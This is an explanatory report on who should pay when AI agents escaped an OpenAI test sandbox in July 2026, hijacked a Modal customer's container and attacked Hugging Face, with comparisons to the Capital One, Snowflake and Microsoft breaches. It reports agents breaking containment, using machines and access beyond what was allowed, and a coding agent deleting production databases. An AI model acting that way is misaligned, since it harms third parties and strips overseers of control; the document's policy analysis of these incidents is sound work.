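The rule seems never to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a summary based on a March 2025 copy, lists it as a proposal. VoveID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 company blog post, describes the final version as still to come. President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reports in January 2025, but the identity checks rest on the 2021 order, which he signed in his first term.

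California came closer to making such duties law. SB 1047, a bill on AI safety that the state legislature passed in August 2024, applied to anyone operating a computing cluster that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second. When a customer used enough of the cluster to train one of the very large models the bill covered, the operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
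- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- log the internet addresses from which the customer connected
- keep records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly all resources training or running models under the customer's control.

The shutdown duty resembles what Hugging Face needed from Modal in July. But the bill required only that operators be able to shut a customer down, and gave outsiders no right to demand a shutdown. A small tenant would also have been below the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their cost and size, with too little regard for how risky their uses were. California left the cluster duties out of SB 53, the AI safety act that Newsom signed a year later.

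The idea has survived those setbacks. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a Vanderbilt University paper with sample legislation, proposes identity checks, among other rules, for the big cloud companies. Luo (2026) proposes that providers identify customers, preserve records, report certain high-risk activity and suspend access in targeted cases, so that governments don't have to rely entirely on liability after the damage is done. The United States now has a rule that makes data centres look closely at some customers, but it works through export controls. The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026 and concerns remote access to advanced chips by companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

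Identity checks would have done little to prevent the July attack, because the agents took over an existing Modal customer's container instead of opening an account. Better records, such as a log of the addresses that connected to the container, might have pointed investigators towards OpenAI sooner. A prompt shutdown fits the July case best of the duties in these proposals.

### Privacy, small providers and careless tenants

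Customers put private data and valuable code on rented machines, and many would leave a provider that inspected either. Heim and colleagues consider such direct access unacceptable. They would rely on billing records and hardware measurements, which can show roughly what kind of work a customer is doing. In the longer term they hope for "confidential computing", in which special chips let a customer prove one fact about a program without revealing the rest. Developers have not yet fully tested the chips for this purpose.

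This is a strong objection to constant inspection but a weak one to the other duties. A default login requires no inspection. A provider responding to a victim's report can start from the victim's evidence and look at a single container. Monitoring traffic volumes and destinations is a harder case, because a list of the outside systems a customer contacts can reveal the customer's clients or plans.

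Small providers would struggle to keep someone on duty at all hours. Most members of the trade group behind i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) are small or medium-sized businesses. The invented example shows that a fixed cost can make a platform-wide safeguard poor value for a company with few tenants. Regulators can scale the duty to the provider's size, as the 2024 rule tried to do. But exempting small providers completely would be a mistake, because attackers and careless tenants could move to them. Even a small company can publish an address for urgent reports and arrange for someone to answer them.

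Attack traffic can also look like ordinary use. In AIR's test, every connection from the sandbox went to an approved server. The methods Heim and colleagues describe work best for large jobs such as training a model, and a small container relaying web requests is much harder to pick out. Detectors can also accuse innocent customers. One that wrongly flagged one workload in a thousand would raise 100 false alarms a day on a platform running 100,000 workloads daily. It would therefore be unfair to make a provider liable for every attack it failed to notice, but a provider that ignored a detailed report from a victim would have much less excuse.

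Finally, tenants may grow careless if they expect the provider to protect them. ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility* notes that a provider lacks oversight of how securely its customers use its tools, so it might not notice them taking more risks. The danger is probably greatest when a platform's defaults are inconsistent. A developer who has used Modal's Servers, which require a token, could easily assume that a Web Function does too. The remedy is to make the defaults consistent and leave responsibility with a tenant that deliberately turns one off.

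## The case for shared duties and joint liability

The arguments against OpenAI, the tenant and Modal can all be right at once, because each party controlled something different. A fourth position therefore holds that each party owes the containment duty that matches what it controls, and that the victim may collect its whole loss from any party whose failure helped cause it (joint and several liability). The party that pays can then recover money from the others according to their shares of the fault (apportionment).

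In the July case, OpenAI would be responsible for maintaining a working sandbox and promptly searching for agents that escaped. The tenant would be responsible for requiring a login. Modal would be responsible for sound isolation, reasonable defaults and a quick shutdown when a victim reported an attack. A party that fulfilled its duties would pay nothing, so Modal would be liable only if a court found fault with its defaults or its response, not merely because the agents passed through its machines.

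### Why the victim gets to choose

On 13 July Hugging Face knew that the agents were using a container on Modal, but another week passed before OpenAI realised that they were its own. If OpenAI had never found out, Hugging Face could only have claimed against the tenant and Modal. If each party had to pay only its own share, Hugging Face would have borne OpenAI's share itself. Under joint liability, a tenant or provider at fault would have to cover OpenAI's share until somebody identified OpenAI, which would give both a strong reason to keep connection logs and help trace the agents.

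Joint liability also protects the victim when one party can't pay. If the tenant is a student without the money, Hugging Face could collect the student's share from OpenAI. Someone has to bear that loss, and supporters of joint liability think it should be a company that was at fault. Hugging Face was partly at fault too, by its own account of its weaknesses, but American courts usually subtract the victim's share before deciding what the others owe.

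Liability also affects how parties behave before an attack. Under the standard contracts, a provider risks more by suspending an innocent customer than by waiting too long to act. The prospect of having to compensate outside victims would help balance those risks.

Joint liability still requires proof that somebody was careless, unless a court applies strict liability. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior argued that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as they could if a driverless car ran a red light. The case seems similar when an agent gets into a stranger's servers during a supposedly closed test. The inference is weaker against Modal, since an attack can pass through a well-run platform.

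### Who argues for it

No company involved in the July breach appears to have endorsed the whole position. Some of the closest versions come from people writing about other technologies.

In *Machines without Principals* (2014), David Vladeck, a law professor who once ran consumer protection at the FTC, suggested that courts could treat the companies that build a driverless car as a "common enterprise" and hold them jointly liable for its accidents. An injured person would not have to find out whether the sensors or the software had failed. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission made a similar recommendation for products and services that several companies provide as a unit. If a victim could show that some part of the unit had caused the harm, but not which part, all the providers would be jointly liable.

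Both proposals rely on the companies having worked together. OpenAI and Modal's tenant were strangers, so a court could hardly call them a common enterprise. Hugging Face would have to make the more ordinary argument that separate careless acts combined to cause a single loss.

Vellante and Case, the analysts who proposed the "shared accountability" model, give a reason that applies better to strangers. They argued in SiliconANGLE that an agent can receive a goal, use an identity and take thousands of steps before any person knows about it. The party that set the goal may therefore not be the one whose credentials the agent used or whose machine it ran on, and none of them sees the whole attack. Their model addresses who pays, but it does not go as far as letting the victim collect the full amount from one party.

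American law already allows more than one company to be held liable for an AI system's decision. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, a Casualty Actuarial Society article for insurance specialists, describes a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. In July 2024, a federal court in California let the case proceed on the basis that both an employer and Workday could be directly liable for discriminatory hiring decisions. The ruling was preliminary, and Workday had a contract with the employers, so the case offers only modest support for a claim against companies that never dealt with each other.

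In September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. He also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible when a tool does something unforeseen. That question doesn't arise in the July case, because OpenAI was both the developer and the user.

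Anthropic, a likely defendant, lent some support to joint liability in a policy framework published in June. It argued that complying with a federal AI safety regime should not by itself give a company immunity under state law (Anthropic, 2026). This claim is narrower than the case for joint liability, but both treat performing a duty and paying for harm as separate questions. Anthropic's position also carries more weight because it goes against the company's financial interest. The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from ARI, a US policy group, recommended more research into combining different approaches to liability for autonomous AI, but did not settle on one combination.

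### What Hugging Face asked for

So far nobody appears to have tested any of these rules on the July loss. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has no plans to sue. In late July he publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' execution traces, the step-by-step records of what they did, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences.

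The $100 million is a poor estimate of what the breach cost. Delangue asked for it in computing power for future work, and Hugging Face does not seem to have published a figure for its losses. The day after the request, Nvidia launched an alliance to promote open AI models for security. Hugging Face was a founding member, and OpenAI did not belong. Delangue asked only OpenAI for the computing power, although Modal's tenant and perhaps Modal had also played a part in the breach.

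Negligence law exists mainly to compensate people for somebody else's careless mistakes, and a lab that had taken every reasonable precaution would have a better defence than a careless one. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* argued nearly the opposite. It said that OpenAI's debt depends on the cause of the escape, and that OpenAI "owes an apology rather than a fund" if an engineer misconfigured the sandbox. An agent that broke out by itself, in its view, would be a new kind of threat, and the industry would have to develop new defences against it.

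By 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither request. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a technical report at the time. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August and allowed the outside review by staff of METR and Redwood Research, whom it did not pay. Outsiders therefore learned a good deal, but OpenAI does not appear to have released the full traces that Delangue wanted. Those traces could show competitors how its models behave without their usual safeguards.

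OpenAI gave Hugging Face some help by contributing to the post-mortem and adding the company to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security work. The access probably addressed a problem Hugging Face had when it tried to analyse the intrusion. Commercial AI tools refused to process the attacker's code, so the company ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own servers to review more than 17,000 actions.

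On 3 September OpenAI announced a $1 billion commitment to people who protect essential services in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The money covers subsidised access to OpenAI's security products, training, technical support and partnerships. The sum is ten times what Delangue asked for, but its purpose and recipients are different. By early December neither company appeared to have announced a payment, a gift of computing power or a settlement.

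OpenAI had good commercial reasons to refuse to pay $100 million. As The Next Web pointed out, paying would set a price for a kind of accident that will probably happen again. But without a payment or a ruling, neither the next victim nor an insurer setting a premium has a price to refer to.

### Caps and indemnities

Contracts for cloud and AI services usually limit what one side can recover from the other. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*, an entry in a database of companies' terms, lists such clauses for 285 of 352 platforms. Anthropic's commercial terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither side can claim for indirect losses such as lost profits or lost data. Its consumer terms, which ConductAtlas quotes, set the limit at the greater of 12 months' fees or $100.

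AWS's standard agreement has long capped its liability, based on what the customer paid over 12 months for the services that caused the problem. Modal's agreement also has a cap. Providers have a fair reason to want one, since they can't charge a customer $100 a month and also guarantee that customer's whole business.

The cap is far smaller than the cost of a serious breach. IBM's 2025 survey put the average cost of a data breach at about $4.4 million worldwide. The table below applies a cap of 12 months' fees to a $5 million loss for invented customers.

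| Customer's monthly spending | Cap | Share of a $5 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0 (free account) | $0 | 0% |
| $100 | $1,200 | 0.024% |
| $5,000 | $60,000 | 1.2% |
| $100,000 | $1.2 million | 24% |

A customer would have to spend about $417,000 a month for the cap to reach the full $5 million. Even then, the customer might recover less, because the ban on claiming indirect losses could exclude part of the bill before the cap applied.

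None of this limits an outside victim's claim, because the victim never agreed to it, just as Modal's table of duties does not bind Hugging Face, which never agreed to it. Anthropic's consumer terms refer to its liability "to you or any third party under these terms", but a company that never accepted the terms could still sue for negligence. A victim that was also the lab's customer would be in a weaker position, since the lab could argue that the cap in their contract covered the attack.

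Even after the victim has been paid, liability caps can still limit what one defendant recovers from another. Suppose Hugging Face collected $5 million from the tenant, and a court found Modal 20% at fault. Modal's share would be $1 million. If Modal's cap were 12 months' fees and covered this kind of claim, a tenant spending $100 a month could recover at most $1,200 of that share. The tenant's claim against OpenAI would have no such limit, because the two had no contract. In a case like July's, where OpenAI would probably bear most of the fault, the claim against OpenAI matters far more than the one against Modal.

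An indemnity can shift the cost further. AWS's agreement requires customers to cover its losses from third-party claims about their use of the service, and the liability cap does not apply to this indemnity. If AWS had hosted the application and compensated Hugging Face, it could have tried to recover the full amount from the tenant, even if a court had found AWS partly at fault. Legislators who wanted parties to pay according to their fault would have to decide when contracts can override that division. It seems reasonable to let two large companies negotiate this and to protect a small customer who accepted standard terms.

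Labs give indemnities as well as receive them. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic had disclosed indemnities with no cap. These help the companies that negotiated them, but the owner of a server that an agent attacks by chance is unlikely to be one of those companies.

### Will insurance pay?

Insurance could make joint liability much less frightening, because a small tenant or provider would pay a premium instead of risking ruin. But insurers are still deciding which losses from AI to cover.

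Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to choose to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. Verisk, which drafts policy wording that many insurers use, wrote the exclusions. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and physical damage, so the exclusions would matter most in cases such as an agent disabling hospital equipment. A cyber policy or a technology company's professional liability policy is more likely to apply to a loss like Hugging Face's.

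Many cyber insurance policies were written with human attackers in mind. *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (Reuters, August 2026) reported that the industry was working out whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of an attacker and who is liable for what it does. A policy that covers "unauthorized access" would probably cover Hugging Face, since nobody had authorized the agents to enter its servers, but the insurer could dispute the claim if the policy requires a malicious person, because no person had directed the attack.

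An agent can also cause damage without any intruder. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) opens with a coding agent that deleted production databases at PocketOS, a software company, in April 2026. If a company gives an agent access and the agent destroys the company's data, a policy that covers only unauthorized access may pay nothing.

*CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers. The report has a grid of six kinds of AI event and eleven kinds of policy, and each insurer is supposed to mark every square as covered, excluded or unclear. CyberCube left all 66 squares blank because the answers differ between insurers, so a provider or tenant can't assume that a policy covers an agent's attack just because a competitor's does.

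The pricing and underwriting of agent liability are also unsettled, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society article. Insurers usually base premiums on past claims, and there have been few involving agents. Thousands of customers can use the same model, so one flaw could produce many claims at once, which are harder to insure than unrelated accidents.

Anthropic has told investors about several of these problems. Its IPO prospectus warned that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents under an uncertain legal framework, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Anthropic also doubted whether the caps in its contracts would be "enforceable or adequate", according to Free Press Journal. The company said it was unclear whether the law would treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else.

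The public filing on 26 October covered larger dangers. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Sellers reports that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, and that Anthropic's insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These warnings show that even a rich defendant with insurance may not pay in full after a disaster, although they don't show that Anthropic expects such losses, because companies have a legal incentive to list every risk in a prospectus.

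Insurance also doesn't settle who was at fault. If Hugging Face's insurer pays for the July loss, it can usually take over the company's legal claims and sue whoever was responsible. The insurer might well be more willing to sue than Delangue, who has to work with other AI companies.

### If everyone is responsible, who is in charge?

People who share a duty sometimes leave it to each other. Modal could expect the tenant to watch its application, the tenant could expect Modal to watch its platform, and OpenAI could expect both to secure their own machines. Joint liability may make this less likely, since a party that does nothing could end up paying everyone's share of the damages. But engineers would still need a separate agreement on whom to call when an incident happens outside working hours.

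One reply is to name a lead for each stage. The lab would lead on containing its agents, and the tenant would lead on securing its application against outsiders. Once an agent was using a rented machine, the provider would lead on shutting the agent down, because the provider can reach the machine even when the tenant is unavailable. The lab would then lead on tracing what its agents had done and warning other victims, since that work requires the lab's transcripts.

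The plan's last step has a gap, because for a week in July nobody knew which lab to call. Until the lab came forward, the provider would have to keep the lead, preserve the evidence and warn anyone it could identify. Naming a lead also could not give the other parties immunity. If Modal led the shutdown and was slow, the tenant should still have to explain why it had ignored a warning. Naming leads therefore does more to address the complaint about confusion than to settle who pays.

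### The marginal party with the whole bill

Joint liability can be harsh on a party that made a small mistake. A tenant that was 5% at fault could have to pay everything, then try to recover the other 95% from the others. In July the tenant would probably have recovered the money if it could afford to wait, because OpenAI is identifiable and has plenty of money. It would struggle to recover it if the agent belonged to an unknown group, a bankrupt startup or a lab in a country that ignores American judgments.

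American environmental law offers a partial remedy. Courts have often held companies jointly liable for cleaning up toxic waste sites, including companies that had sent very little waste. In 1986 Congress encouraged the government to offer these minor contributors early settlements, so that they could pay a limited amount and leave the case. A similar rule for tenants could let a student who forgot a login pay a modest sum. But the victim would lose some protection when the main culprit can't pay, so a legislature would have to choose between protecting victims and limiting what minor contributors owe.

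Small providers face the same risk from each of their tenants, any of whom could make a mistake. They also have fewer customers to share the cost of insurance. If premiums rose far enough, some would close or sell to larger clouds, and customers would lose cheaper or more specialised services. This worry is plausible, but nobody can say how large the effect would be until insurers settle their prices.

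Many countries put all liability for a nuclear accident on the plant's operator, partly so that every supplier does not have to insure against the same accident. A similar rule for AI would make the lab pay the victim and spare small providers the expense, but it would also remove much of those providers' financial reason to fix bad default settings or answer urgent reports. A compromise would let victims collect in full from the lab and limit what they could collect from small providers and tenants, except those that ignored a clear warning. If the agent could not be identified, the victim would still go partly unpaid unless the labs also had to contribute to a common fund.

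## How earlier cloud breaches were blamed

Cloud providers have sometimes been blamed for breaches, despite a common belief that blame stops with whoever misconfigured the system. Modal's account of the July breach, in which its platform stayed secure and a customer left an application open, fits that belief. After a hacker stole Capital One's data from Amazon's cloud in 2019, a regulator likewise fined the bank and took no action against Amazon. But lawsuits against Amazon over the same breach survived early challenges in two countries, and in 2024 a US government board blamed Microsoft for a break-in that its customers could not have prevented.

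### Capital One's firewall

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, took personal information about roughly 98 million Americans and 6 million Canadians from storage that Capital One rented from AWS. Most of these people had applied for the bank's credit cards. Thompson got the Social Security numbers of about 144,700 of them and the linked bank account numbers of about 80,000, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*. Capital One did not learn of the theft until 17 July, when an outsider contacted the bank.

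Thompson got in through a web application firewall, a program that filters traffic to a website. Capital One had misconfigured it, so she could make it send requests of her choosing, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF). She aimed these requests at AWS's metadata service, which gives programs on a rented machine temporary credentials for other parts of the cloud. Only software on the machine can reach that service, but the firewall ran there, so it could fetch the credentials and pass them to her. The credentials were valuable because the firewall had far more access than it needed. According to Krebs on Security's *What we can learn from the Capital One hack* (2019), it could list and read every file in the bank's storage buckets.

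Both companies controlled safeguards that could have limited the breach. Capital One ran the firewall and chose its permissions, and narrower ones would have let the credentials open much less. AWS had designed the metadata service, which responded to any program on the machine without a further check. A stricter service would probably have prevented Thompson from getting the credentials at all.

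The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. The OCC (2020) said the bank had failed to assess the risks properly before moving much of its computing to the cloud, and was then slow to fix the problems. According to the order, the failures began around 2015 and included weak network controls, weak protection against data loss and poor handling of security alerts. The OCC also criticised the bank's internal auditors for missing many of the weaknesses and its board for not acting effectively. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings.

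The OCC therefore placed responsibility well beyond whoever misconfigured the firewall, but only within the bank. This is weak evidence that Amazon did nothing wrong, because the OCC supervises banks and was enforcing bank rules. The fine went to the US Treasury, not to the people whose data Thompson took.

### The lawsuits against Amazon

People affected by the breach filed more than 60 lawsuits in the United States, which were heard by one federal judge in Virginia. They accused both Capital One and Amazon of negligence, among other things. In September 2020 the judge allowed negligence claims to proceed against both companies, at least in part (Mealey's, 2020). At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The ruling meant that Amazon could owe a duty to people who had dealt only with its customer, but it did not establish that Amazon had been careless.

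Capital One asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that Virginia's negligence law had so far applied only to physical injury, not to purely economic loss. Amazon joined the request, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Joins Capital One to Question Court’s Cloud Hack Ruling* (2020). The judge refused but later agreed to put the question of duty to the Virginia Supreme Court, which declined to answer it.

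In July 2021 Amazon asked for judgment in its favour on every claim without a trial. The plaintiffs responded that Amazon had taken on a duty of reasonable care, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs argue Amazon, Capital One can't escape data breach case*. The judge heard arguments that September but had not ruled when the parties agreed to settle in December, and no US court ever decided whether Amazon had been careless. By the time of the settlement, Amazon and Capital One had produced nearly 3 million pages of documents and the plaintiffs' lawyers had taken 48 depositions.

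The settlement created a fund of $190 million, less than $2 for each of the 98 million people it covered, and their lawyers asked for about $63 million of it in fees. The average is a little misleading because most people did not file a claim. The federal court noted in its *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022) that hundreds of thousands had filed and that the lawyers expected valid claims for out-of-pocket losses to be paid in full or nearly so. Each person could claim up to $25,000 for such losses, and everyone could have at least three years of identity protection.

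Capital One also promised to change its security practices. The court's order contains no such promise from Amazon and does not record whether Amazon contributed to the fund. The settlement ended the claims against both companies, so the court never decided whether Amazon was liable.

### Amazon's metadata service

Senator Ron Wyden asked Amazon about its role soon after the breach became public. In an August 2019 letter, quoted by Compliance Alliance, he argued that when several organisations make similar configuration errors, it is time to ask whether the technology should be safer and whether its maker "shares responsibility for the breaches". His argument is much the same as the one for secure defaults, and its strength depends on how many customers make the mistake.

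Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief information security officer, replied that he knew of no other noteworthy compromises of AWS customers by this method. He also denied that SSRF was the main factor in the Capital One breach. But AWS promised to do more for its customers, including scanning the internet for their exposed firewalls, according to CIO Dive.

In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the FTC to investigate whether Amazon's failure to protect its servers from SSRF was an unfair business practice. *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Wyden's office, quotes their claim that Amazon "knew, or should have known" about the weakness. The senators attached an email to show that Amazon had known. According to CIO Dive, they also said that Google and Microsoft already had mandatory protections against such attacks. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter, according to The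 Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*, but does not appear to have brought a case.

In November 2019, less than a month after the senators' letter, AWS released a second version of the metadata service. A program could get credentials from the old version with one simple request. The new version requires the program to first obtain a secret token, using a type of request that badly configured firewalls rarely pass on, and then include the token in every later request. The service does not issue tokens to requests containing the header that proxies usually add, and by default the token cannot leave the machine that requested it.

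In *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, AWS called the old version "fully secure" and the new protections "belt and suspenders", presenting the change as an extra safeguard rather than a repair. It also argued that its method was more effective than requiring programs to add a fixed header, a set line of text, to their requests, as Google and Microsoft did. AWS had found that many SSRF flaws let an attacker add such a header. That is a reasonable technical point, but it does not explain why AWS had offered no comparable protection before the breach.

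AWS left both versions switched on by default. Customers had to turn off the old version to get the full benefit, and those most likely to misconfigure a firewall were probably the least likely to do so. AWS did not announce until November 2023 that new types of machine would use only the second version unless the customer enabled the first, as InfoQ (2023) reported. AWS had been similarly slow with its storage buckets. Exposed cloud metadata was still a problem in July 2026, when Hugging Face listed it among the weaknesses in its own systems.

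### Two answers from Canada

Canadian courts faced Amazon's contract argument more directly. In Quebec, people affected by the breach asked to bring a class action against Amazon and Capital One. Amazon responded that it had dealt only with Capital One, had promised the bank's customers nothing, and could not be liable to them under privacy law because Capital One had collected their data.

In *Royer c. Capital One Bank (Canada Branch)* (2023), the Quebec Superior Court was not persuaded by Amazon's argument. The judge observed that the province's privacy statute puts duties on businesses that hold personal information, and does not limit those duties to businesses that have a contract with the people concerned. Amazon had cited no Canadian judgment to support its position. It had relied on guidance from Canada's privacy commissioner that a company remains responsible for data it hands to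 somebody else, but the judge pointed out that this does not relieve the company that receives the data. The plaintiffs only had to show an arguable case at this stage, so the judge found a "real possibility" of fault by Amazon without deciding whether it was at fault.

The ruling gave less support to joint liability. The plaintiffs wanted the two companies to be solidarily liable, which is Quebec's closest equivalent to joint and several liability. The judge's preliminary view was that they could not be, because Capital One's duty came from its contracts with customers and any duty of Amazon's came from elsewhere. He left the final decision to the trial judge. Amazon had argued that the plaintiffs could get at most liability *in solidum*, a looser arrangement. A victim can still generally collect the full amount from either party under it, so the distinction might matter little to them.

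Quebec's Court of Appeal dismissed the companies' appeals in February 2025 and widened the kinds of damages the class could seek. On 19 March 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear another appeal. Seven years after the breach, a court can therefore still decide whether Amazon was partly to blame for a theft that began with its customer's firewall.

In Ontario, by contrast, a judge threw out a similar claim against Capital One and Amazon in 2021, and the province's Court of Appeal agreed, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Del Giudice v. Thompson*. The plaintiffs had expanded their case into a $240 billion lawsuit that broke the rules on how to present a claim. The Quebec judge thought such procedural problems had probably decided the Ontario case. But the Ontario courts also found no valid legal claim, so better drafting might not have saved it.

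### Snowflake's missing second factor

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In the spring of 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to log in to many of its customers' accounts. Malware had collected the passwords from computers belonging to the customers' employees and contractors. The accounts did not require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, so a password was enough to get in.

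Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, reported in June that every incident it had handled traced back to stolen customer credentials. It found no evidence that the intruders had got in by breaching Snowflake's own systems. Some of the passwords had been circulating since 2020 and still worked because nobody had changed them. The affected customers had also not limited logins to trusted network addresses. Mandiant and Snowflake notified roughly 165 organisations that they might be exposed. Snowflake had brought Mandiant in to help, so the finding was not fully independent, but it matches how the attackers got into each account.

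On these facts the customers controlled the weak point, just as Modal's tenant controlled whether its application required a login. But Snowflake controlled the default, which left users to sign up for a second factor themselves. Snowflake did not give administrators a general option to require it for everyone in an account until July 2024, after the thefts. Wyden's argument about repeated mistakes therefore fits Snowflake much better than Capital One. One bank with a bad firewall may just be careless, but when as many as 165 organisations leave the same gap, the product's design is probably part of the reason.

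AT&T was among the victims and lost records of calls and texts for nearly all of its mobile customers. People whose data was stolen sued both Snowflake and the companies that had stored data with it. In October 2024 a federal panel brought many of these cases together in Montana, where Snowflake has its main executive office. This allowed one court to consider the conduct of both Snowflake and its customers.

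The early settlements came from Snowflake's customers. In 2025, AT&T agreed to pay $177 million over two breaches, including $28 million for the Snowflake theft. Advance Auto Parts agreed to pay $10 million, and the retailer Neiman Marcus $3.5 million. These companies dealt directly with the people suing, which made them easier to sue than Snowflake. Settling also avoids a ruling, so the payments are weak evidence of how a court would have divided the fault.

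Snowflake has maintained that no flaw or breach of its platform caused the thefts, but it still changed its default. From October 2024 it required a second factor from people who signed in to new accounts with a password, and that December it announced a plan to phase out password-only logins for existing customers. Snowflake took the first step about four months after Mandiant's report, a small fraction of the time AWS took to change its metadata default. Snowflake had more reason to hurry, because criminals had attacked many of its customers at once and newspapers were naming those customers.

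### Microsoft's signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The accounts were on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for businesses and governments, and included those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

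When someone logs in to such a service, it issues a token, a small file that proves who the person is. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, and the email servers accept any token with a valid signature. The hackers had somehow obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for signing in to consumer accounts. The key should not have worked for business or government email, but a flaw in Microsoft's software allowed it to. The hackers could therefore create their own tokens and open mailboxes without logging in, so neither a password nor a second login factor would have stopped them.

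The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the US government, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and had left the old key in use. It did not detect the key's theft on its own. It also told the public how the hackers had probably obtained the key, then took months to correct that explanation after realising it lacked the evidence. The board found that other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft did not.

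The board's criticism of Microsoft's logs is the most useful part of its report for the July case. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for a more expensive licence that included a record of each time somebody opened a message, and had written its own alert for unusual access. Customers on cheaper licences did not have those records. The board thought that cloud providers should supply the logs needed to detect an intrusion as a basic part of the service, at no extra charge, even though Microsoft had no contractual duty to include them and charging more for a better product is normal.

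Microsoft had already agreed in July 2023, about a week after announcing the breach, to give customers on standard licences many of the premium records and to keep them for 180 days instead of 90. In June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. The board could not impose a fine, and no regulator or court appears to have made Microsoft pay over the breach.

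### The three cases compared

| | Capital One, 2019 | Snowflake, 2024 | Microsoft, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | The bank's firewall and permissions; AWS's metadata service then gave out credentials | Customers' passwords, with no second factor | Microsoft's signing key and token checks |
| Who controlled it | Mostly the customer | The customers, though Snowflake set the default | The provider |
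| Main finding | OCC faulted the bank's management of risk | Mandiant found no breach of Snowflake's own systems behind the thefts | Review board blamed Microsoft |
| Known payments | $80 million fine for the bank; $190 million settlement fund | AT&T $28 million, Advance Auto Parts $10 million, Neiman Marcus $3.5 million | None known |
| What the provider changed | Safer metadata service in 2019, later the default on new types of machine | Second factor required in new accounts from October 2024 | More logs at no extra charge |
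| Provider's view of its own fault | Blamed the customer's configuration | Denied that its platform was at fault | Accepted responsibility |

The party that was blamed most was not always the one that paid. Microsoft received the harshest official criticism of any provider in the table and seems to have paid nothing, while AT&T paid millions over accounts for which Snowflake had not required two-factor authentication. Much of this difference depends on who was hurt and who could sue. Capital One and AT&T had lost data about millions of consumers, whose lawyers could combine small claims into one large case. The victims in Microsoft's case were mostly government bodies and other organisations, many of which rely on its products and would find it awkward to sue.

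### Does the contract decide who is to blame?

The outcomes in the table mostly match the shared-responsibility model, as set out in the cloud companies' lists of duties. Customers paid when their own settings or passwords failed, and investigators blamed the provider when its own keys failed.

The reasons behind these findings are less favourable to providers. The OCC did not need to rely on a contract with AWS to find Capital One at fault, because banks must protect their customers' data whatever they agree with a supplier. Mandiant was reporting how the attackers got in and had no reason to decide who should have required a second factor. The review board's complaint about the logs concerned something the contract allowed, which makes it the clearest case of an investigator looking past the agreed division of duties.

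Courts have been unwilling to dismiss cases early because of a provider's contract with its customer. The Virginia and Quebec rulings both let people who weren't party to Amazon's contract with Capital One sue Amazon. In October 2024, a federal court in California ruled similarly on Accellion, which sold file-transfer software. People whose personal information had leaked from the software sued, and the court found it plausible that Accellion owed them a duty of care, according to Inside Class Actions' *California federal court finds plaintiffs plausibly alleged that cloud solution company owed* (2024). That case involved alleged flaws in Accellion's own product, so it is less useful to someone who blames a provider for a customer's bad settings.

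All of these were preliminary decisions, and Ontario's courts disagreed. None of the three main cases appears to have produced a final judgment that a provider must pay for its customer's misconfiguration. Modal could fairly say that the record contains no clear example of a provider losing on facts like its own. Hugging Face could reply that the providers in these cases settled or are still litigating, and that courts have repeatedly refused to treat the lack of a contract as a complete defense.

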